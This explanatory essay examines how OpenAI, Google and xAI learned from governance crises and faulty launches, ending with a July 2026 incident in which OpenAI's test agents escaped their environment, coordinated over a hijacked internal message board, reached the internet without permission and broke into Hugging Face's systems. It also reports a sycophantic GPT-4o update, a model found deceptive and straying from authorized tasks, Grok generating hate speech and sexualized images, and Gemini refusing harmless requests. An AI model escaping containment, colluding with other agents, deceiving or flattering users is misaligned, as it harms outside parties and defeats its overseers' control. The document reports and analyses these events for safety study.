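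Two months later, the public learned that departing employees could lose their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision. Twelve former employees told the court in 2025 that he had lied about how much he knew. The provision covered only departing employees, but people who expect to lose their savings if they criticize a company after leaving may also be cautious about criticizing it while they work there.

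OpenAI's board also gained a safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Taylor testified that the nonprofit needs this committee but the for-profit company does not.

The largest change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The deal also removed the limit on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence. The original agreements had excluded that technology.

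The foundation still oversees the company's chief executive, but the two boards are almost identical. By May 2026 the foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman headed both organizations. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Altman could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman resisted the question for a while, then answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

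David Schizer, a law professor and paid expert for Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in the restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford, and Schizer answered that the foundation could have had more.

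### What the crisis caused

The crisis clearly caused the change of directors and the WilmerHale review. OpenAI had three empty board seats and would probably have added some directors anyway, but three of the four who voted against Altman would not have left that week. The hotline and the conflict policy came out of the same process, though a company growing this quickly might have adopted both eventually.

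OpenAI's founders were already discussing for-profit structures in 2017, six years before the crisis, because they needed more computing power than donations could buy. The crisis may still have made investors more eager for the restructuring, since they had just watched a board with no duty to them put their money at risk. Outside opposition probably also shaped the final arrangement, because in May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to free the for-profit company from the nonprofit board's control.

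Changes to safety work are similarly hard to attribute to the crisis. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. Later that year it told Campbell it was dissolving her team, which worked on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Sutskever might have stayed longer without the crisis, but by Campbell's account the shift toward products was already under way.

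The table applies the three checks for lasting change. It treats another serious conflict between the directors and the chief executive as the next comparable event.

| Change | Did the crisis cause it? | Still in force? | Staff and authority? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, larger board | Yes | Yes, with eight members in May 2026 | Oversees Altman, who is also a member | No comparable public conflict yet |
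| WilmerHale review | Yes | Finished in March 2024 | Had access to staff and documents | Supported Altman's return but left the dispute over his candor open |
| Hotline and conflict policy | Probably | No announced change | No public figures on staff or reports | Unknown |
| Safety committee | Possibly | Yes | Its chair sits only on the foundation's board | Not tested in a conflict with Altman |
| Public benefit corporation | Mostly not | Yes | Foundation oversees it through nearly the same directors | Not tested in a conflict with Altman |

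Most of the reforms are still in force, but none has yet been shown to work in a comparable conflict. The board's membership has changed without a crisis, which is a modest sign of stability. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Fortune (2025) reports. His departure did not test whether the other directors could overrule Altman. Later launches and the Hugging Face incident of 2026 are better tests of OpenAI's safety work than of the board's power over its chief executive.

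### A stronger board or a safer chief executive

On a favorable view, the crisis exposed a defective board, and OpenAI repaired it. The old board had six members, three of whom worked for the company. It had empty seats, no reliable way to check what Altman said, and no plan for the consequences of its most important decision. The new board has eight members, only one of whom is an executive, and several have run or overseen large organizations. It also has more committees and a hotline.

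Critics can read the same events as a lesson in how to prevent another removal. Altman agreed to return only if the old directors left, and he helped choose their replacements. He then regained his board seat, and Microsoft, which had helped force the board to back down, ended up with a larger stake than the nonprofit. No rule had to change to deter future directors, who know that three of the four people who voted against Altman lost their seats within days.

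The crisis probably repaired some of the board's procedures. There is much less evidence that it restored the board's practical power, and the lack of that power decided the outcome. Directors can learn of a problem through a hotline, but the hotline does not stop employees from leaving for Microsoft if the directors act on what they learn.

Some improvements could both strengthen the board and protect Altman. WilmerHale criticized the old directors for acting without a full inquiry or advance notice to important partners. A future board that avoided these mistakes would make a fairer and better-informed decision, but the longer process would also give a chief executive weeks to rally staff and investors before the vote.

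Altman's continued tenure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's board is effective or compliant. Suppose an effective board has a 5 percent chance each year of openly overruling its chief executive, while a compliant one never does. If the two kinds of board seemed equally likely in November 2023, three years without such a decision would lower the probability that the board is effective from 50 percent to only about 46 percent. The directors could give outsiders better evidence without waiting for a crisis, for example by publishing how many hotline reports reach them directly and how often they meet without Altman.

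## Rushed and faulty launches at OpenAI, Google and xAI

An AI developer may have one boardroom crisis in a decade, but it releases new models and features every few months. When a launch goes badly and the company promises to do better, later launches give outsiders some evidence of whether it has. This evidence is imperfect because the next failure is often of a different kind and may not test the earlier fix. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI have each had a series of troubled launches since 2024.

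### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024. The release was the company's first big chance to use its preparedness protocol, a set of tests for whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. In July, The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

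A member of the preparedness team gave a milder account. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was tight. He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with executives, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little time to study the results.

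Under this plan, a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI released, but not necessarily the release date. That is better than ignoring the tests, and employees expected GPT-4o to pass. But even if a week is long enough to run the planned tests, it leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. A member of the preparedness team recalled that the staff's reaction was "Let's not do it again."

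### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

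OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes both the technical cause and the decision to launch. The developer Simon Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage, after calling the first explanation "relatively thin."

During training, a model learns to produce responses that earn high scores. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, so the fault may have come from the combination, as in the accidents that Charles Perrow described.

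Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update:

- Standard sets of test questions gave generally good results.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception mainly tracked progress over time.
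- Some of the experts who chatted with the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

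The good numbers were weak evidence against the testers' doubts because people often like flattery. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update has a 20 percent chance of being too flattering, and that flattering updates do well in the A/B test 90 percent of the time and sound ones 70 percent. A good result then raises the probability that the update is too flattering to about 24 percent. If testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of flattering updates and 20 percent of sound ones, their unease raises it to about 49 percent.

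Those doubts could look more informative in hindsight than they were. OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about half of those updates, the final figure would be only about 28 percent.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality flaws and other behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

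The episode was a poor test of the promise OpenAI had made in 2024. More time would probably not have helped, since some testers had raised doubts before the launch and OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run. But in both years the company went ahead with a release despite employees' misgivings.

### How the new rules have worked since

Little public evidence shows how OpenAI has applied the 2025 rules. In February 2026, a dispute arose over its separate rules for catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. Safety experts said that the company had failed to put in place safeguards, required by its own rules, to catch a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. OpenAI replied that the rules did not require those safeguards in this case. Critics can hold a company to a written rule, but the rule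 is less of a constraint if the company also decides what it means.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, and its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is a more favorable sign, because the 2025 promise should produce such decisions, though outsiders can't tell whether the promise was the reason.

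### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google added a feature for creating images of people to its Gemini chatbot, then turned it off three weeks later. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults. Engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become much more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests.

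Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. His post explains why the model produced bad images, but not how the feature got through Google's checks or who approved it. OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem is more useful here because it describes the decision to launch as well as the fault.

In a memo to staff quoted by 9to5Google, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised broader changes, including "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes," and more testing. In April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving some of its responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind, the division that builds its models. Others had already joined a central trust and safety team. Google was also standardizing launch requirements for AI features and spending more on *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

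The same memo was meant to make Google faster. Moving safety staff closer to the engineers could help them find problems earlier, but it could also leave them working for managers whose launches they might need to delay. Pichai wrote that the moves would create clearer accountability, but did not say who could stop a launch.

Google later moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind too. In *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, Peers called this a belated repair, but he meant a flaw that had held Google back in competing with OpenAI.

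Some evidence suggests that launch reviews remained a problem. In April 2025 the newsletter Transformer quoted a Wired report that several reviewers had quit Google because they felt the company had not fully dealt with their concerns about various launches. Wired also reported that the trust and safety teams had added new roles after the complaints. The quoted passage gives no dates for the departures, so some reviewers may have left before the 2024 changes could take effect.

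### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. It did not publish a *model card*, a document that describes how developers built and tested a model and what its limits are. Google had promised such reporting at the White House in 2023, in a code of conduct for the G7 countries later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

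Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome." According to TIME, Google published a fuller document on April 28.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust." Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). In April, the company had not answered reporters who asked whether the institute was involved.

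Part of the dispute was about what counts as a launch. Google called the March version a "preview" and said a detailed technical report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Their definition makes more sense if a safety report is meant to inform the people exposed to the risk, because they are exposed whether or not the product is called a preview. But a late report does not show that the testing was late or poor. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it, and the lawmakers complained about disclosure rather than any harm the model had done.

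This makes the episode a weak test of the changes Google made after the image failure. It shows only that the new launch requirements, whatever they were, did not stop Google from releasing a major model before its public safety report was ready. Google's competitors had similar lapses. OpenAI published its report on a research tool weeks late and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Critics called Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin. If several rivals cut back on reporting at about the same time, competition is a more likely cause than a flaw specific to Google.

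Google's next major model was a better test of its reporting. In November 2025 the company published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which it said contained more essential information than earlier cards, and a separate report on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The criticism may have helped, though Google had also revised its safety framework that September.

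### Three rounds of trouble with Grok's instructions

xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users found that Grok was blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

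On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI did not say how the change had gone unnoticed.

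The May failure was a fairly direct test of xAI's response in February, when it blamed an employee. In both cases, by xAI's own account, one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval, so the February response had left that weakness in place.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update that had introduced "deprecated code," according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Its engineers ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible. Willison (2025) quotes part of their explanation, which lists three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct," another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Under these instructions, Grok matched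 the hate speech in threads that contained it.

Maginative quotes xAI as saying it had removed the code and "refactored the entire system," meaning restructured it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI also called the failure an isolated incident. That description is hard to accept, because this was at least the third public failure in five months that xAI had traced to Grok's prompt.

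xAI's July explanation does not mention anyone evading review. If the update went through the normal process, the checks xAI promised in May addressed the wrong problem. They were meant to ensure that somebody approved each change, but reviewers also needed to predict how Grok would behave in a thread full of extremists. The monitoring team may have helped xAI respond sooner, since the company says it began investigating that morning, but this kind of monitoring only catches posts after they are public.

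### Grok's image editing

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph of a real person. Users asked Grok to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

xAI did not acknowledge the problem for days. An apology from Grok circulated, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) explains that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it. Its line about a "failure in safeguards" was generated text and did not come from a company investigation. X's first official statement held users responsible and warned that those who made illegal content would face consequences.

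xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they are illegal (Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) gives the wording). US users could still make them in the separate Grok app after the announcement.

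That last finding comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Much of it relies on anonymous former employees, and neither xAI nor X answered the Post's detailed questions. The sources said that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Those teams also struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI, where the AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving, just before the scandal.

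By this account, the weakness was visible. One person who worked on the image generator said that requests to undress people were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. A post on X about the problem got more than 27 million views that June. xAI had also told staff that they could label AI-generated nudes to help train the system, after earlier telling them to skip sexual material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the safeguards were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

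Musk disputed the most serious charge, saying that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok would refuse illegal requests, and that xAI fixed the fault immediately when users tricked the chatbot. But the estimate of 23,000 covers all sexualized images of children, including those without nudity.

A planned audit might have missed all this too. According to Vergnolle, X's three annual risk reports, which European law requires, never assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

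xAI may have learned the wrong lesson from the scandal. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in December, probably in part because of the publicity, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. A company that measures success by usage could easily conclude that the launch had gone well.

xAI did advertise new safety jobs afterward. But Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February, as Fortune (2026) reports, and a former employee said that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt, a remark quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). He did not say that safety was the reason.

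The January restrictions do not seem to have ended the problem. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). xAI meanwhile sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, which fits its original position that users are to blame.

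### Who could stop a launch

The table compares the promises. "Technical" means the company changed the product or its tests. "Authority" means it changed who could block a release or on what grounds.

| Event | Promised change | Kind of change | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testing, May 2024 | More time for tests | Schedule | No public figures on testing time |
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy tests; bad behavior can block a launch | Technical and authority | Sparse and mixed |
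| Gemini images, February 2024 | More testing, standard launch rules, teams moved | Technical; effect on authority unclear | Some reviewers reportedly quit over launches |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Fuller report to follow | Disclosure | More documentation for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Grok, May 2025 | No prompt change without review; public prompts; monitoring | Mainly authority | Another prompt failure in July |
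| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions removed, system rewritten | Technical | Image scandal, with a different cause |
| Grok images, winter 2025–26 | Editing blocks and limits by place and payment | Technical | Explicit content reportedly still there in June |

A company can make a technical fix quickly and test it at once. xAI's engineers could remove an instruction and see whether Grok stopped repeating extremists. But such a fix protects mainly against the same failure, and the next failure usually had a different cause. If xAI's managers had concluded from a quiet autumn in 2025 that the July rewrite had made Grok safe, that would have been superstitious learning.

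OpenAI's 2025 promise goes furthest toward changing who has authority over launches, since an expert's impression can now be enough to block one. But it changed the grounds for the decision more clearly than who makes it. OpenAI's leaders could already have held back the flattering update, and they chose not to. The postmortem does not give the testers a veto, so they still have to persuade someone who may want to launch. NASA's headquarters safety office had a similar limitation after Challenger.

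xAI's rule from May 2025 gave reviewers power over employees who wanted to change a prompt. It gave X's safety teams no power over managers who wanted to release an image editor, and by the Post's account those managers had already heard the warnings. More monitoring or better tests would have told them little that was new.

All these comparisons are somewhat unfair to companies that have improved, because the public sees bad launches but seldom hears about the ones somebody stopped. Suppose a company prepares ten launches a year, and each has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault. With no effective review, the chance of at least one public failure is 89 percent. If a new process catches three-quarters of the faulty launches, the chance is still 40 percent. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the process is equally likely to be effective or useless. After a year with at least one public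 failure, the observer should put the chance that it is useless at about 69 percent. An effective process would stop one or two faulty launches in a typical year, but the public might never learn of them unless the company had already announced a date or an employee talked to a reporter.

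## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and its aftermath

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorization, so it was rare for the industry as well as for OpenAI.

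Outsiders can learn more about OpenAI's mistakes in this incident than they could about those in the 2023 board crisis, when the company released only a summary of WilmerHale's review. The technical report dates the main warnings. A shorter account published with it on August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes who lacked what information.

### Six weeks of warnings

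In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a shared internal service to exchange messages with other agents, although the agents were supposed to work alone. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents had turned the shared service into a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

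A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and started a rebuilt version. Testing resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they soon had a new message board.

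According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or its importance. Two groups of their colleagues had seen it, one in May and one in June. The rebuild also happened to wipe the board, removing a visible sign of the problem from the running service.

The main break-in took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 another internal alert set off an investigation, and a day later responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that for a week the company did not know its own agents were the attackers.

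This looked better in OpenAI's first public statement, where the company said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That was true of the July 19 alert, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and disclosed it publicly.

### The weakness behind each signal

The weeks from late May to July 11 fit Barry Turner's idea of an incubation period, although this one was very short compared with the decades at Aberfan. A committee that reviewed odd behavior by agents once a month would have had one or two chances to notice the pattern.

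The table matches each signal to a latent weakness. Some weaknesses are inferred from the repairs OpenAI later announced, since a company that promises clearer rules for stopping a test probably had unclear ones.

| Signal | Response | Latent weakness | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations in late May | Leaders of the July response did not know of the message board | No dependable route from research staff to security leaders | Coordination |
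| Alert of June 27 | On-call staff let the run continue | Unclear rules on when to stop a run and who decides | Routine |
| Security incident of July 5 | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing | Separate handling of security faults and model misbehavior | Structure |
| Agents' written reasoning in July | No alert, because the monitors were not running | A safeguard missing from these tests | Equipment |

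OpenAI has not explained why the May observations did not reach the leaders who needed them. The team may not have seen why the observations mattered. OpenAI trains its models to work together using an official tool, so an agent that left notes for others might have looked like one using a familiar skill in the wrong place. If so, the team had the information but did not recognize its importance, which Andrew Hopkins lists among the ways organizations miss danger.

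The June 27 decision is easy to condemn in hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a security tool will probably raise some alarms even during a normal run. To judge the on-call staff fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts that spring had turned out to be harmless. But the responders had also found agents communicating in a test where each was supposed to work alone.

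By July 5, the evidence was much stronger, because agents had taken control of a service shared by many research projects. The company resumed the tests two days later. The responders treated the event mainly as a breach of one piece of software, so they fixed that software. The fix did not address the agents' persistence or their habit of cooperating, and the agents found another way out. BP had made a similar mistake when it repaired its refineries and then its pipelines without changing what the two had in common.

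OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the behavior of agents does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories." On July 5 the company needed someone to ask the questions of both a security engineer and an alignment researcher. An on-call security engineer would naturally ask whether there had been an intruder, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would ask why the model would try to escape.

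OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in the shorter account than in the technical report. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," while the shorter account says they "should have." The company had some reason to choose its words carefully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents.

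### Monitors that were not watching

Before the incident, OpenAI had systems that checked a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while it works, for signs of misbehavior. These systems covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. A planned audit based on the same risk ranking would probably have found the coverage satisfactory.

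OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards from these tests, since it wanted to measure the most a model could do and filters that block dangerous requests would have hidden that. That reason does not apply to monitors, because a system that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff need not lower the agent's score. The company seems to have relied on the test environment to contain the agents, much as GitLab's staff had skipped one kind of backup because they trusted the others.

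OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because the investigators had used their knowledge of the incident to make the monitoring better at spotting this type of behavior. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on June 27 nobody stopped the run.

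One part of OpenAI also had working safeguards that another part did not use, and nobody had seen any harm from this until July. After the incident, the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models when customers use them, and agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

The test also had a flaw. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they went on. The flaw would have seemed harmless, because an impossible question in an ordinary exam only lowers everyone's mark.

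### Pausing, watching and stopping

OpenAI first responded by halting some of its work. By July 20 it was blocking all runs of ExploitGym, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model most responsible. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

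A pause is better evidence of serious concern than a promise, because it delays a company's work and costs it money. OpenAI's pause was temporary, and what the company changed before resuming matters more for organizational learning.

OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. It now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For Astra, a more powerful model then in preparation, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

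The monitors will keep using that computing power for as long as the requirement lasts. If a manager switched them off, the company would free about a sixth of the total computing power, and probably nothing bad would happen at first. NASA was in a similar position in the 1990s, when its safety staff looked expensive and the shuttle kept landing safely.

OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause a run or approve its restart. The intended triggers include agents communicating across separate runs without permission, which the team saw in May.

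The monitoring system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 run continued because responders saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose staff receive 100 severe alerts in a year, of which 5 are real, and can settle 60 percent of both the real and the false alerts within half an hour. If runs with unsettled alerts continue by default, 2 real incidents go on while staff investigate. If those runs stop by default, staff halt the 2 real incidents but also 38 harmless runs. Stopping by default is probably worthwhile when a real incident could damage another company, but researchers whose harmless runs were stopped would have reason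 to ask for a looser rule.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, which allows roughly an hour in all. That target seems fast enough for an incident like the one in July, when about three days passed between the first posts on the new message board and the main attack. A future group of agents might need much less time, and the company is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases.

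### What OpenAI added in the autumn

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

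The company then built a central system for tracking and stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. In the summer, however, the main delay was in reaching that decision. More than three weeks passed between the June 27 alert and the end of the ExploitGym runs, nearly all of it before anyone decided to stop them.

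OpenAI's November update, *Managing frontier AI risk*, addresses this more directly, setting out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For this one kind of event, nobody has to decide whether an ambiguous alarm justifies stopping an expensive run. The rule still depends on detection, and in May and July agents reached the internet by routes that OpenAI had not anticipated.

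OpenAI also says that it regularly briefed its board's safety committee and that the committee oversaw the review. The committee was one of the reforms made after the 2023 crisis that no public event had tested before this incident. The incident showed that the committee was active, but it remains unclear whether it ever ordered the company's executives to do something they did not want to do.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

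OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

The clearest link between the two events is leaving an authorized task, which the agents had done in July. OpenAI had also said in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. If the company was applying that requirement, one would expect it to hold back a model on these grounds.

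On July 19, agents running a research model from the same family as Astra broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI stresses that this model was distinct from Astra and had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behavior.

None of this proves that the incident caused the decision. In August, OpenAI gave two separate reasons for slowing down: the incident, and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's rules. The company might have been just as cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra without the attack on Hugging Face. Its 2025 promise to let bad behavior block a launch may also have influenced the decision.

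The decision is still better evidence of change than most of the announcements, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and cited a safety finding as the reason. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, by contrast, it had adjusted the test schedule to fit the launch date.

### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to check the main findings of its investigation, and it invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

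METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is open about the terms:

- OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. This left out the May observations and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. OpenAI asked for one of them.
- The strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned repairs were all out of scope.
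- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that, apart from cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.
- METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

METR's team could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have caught one. The team also admitted to a conflict of interest. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they say this influenced some of their judgments while drafting it.

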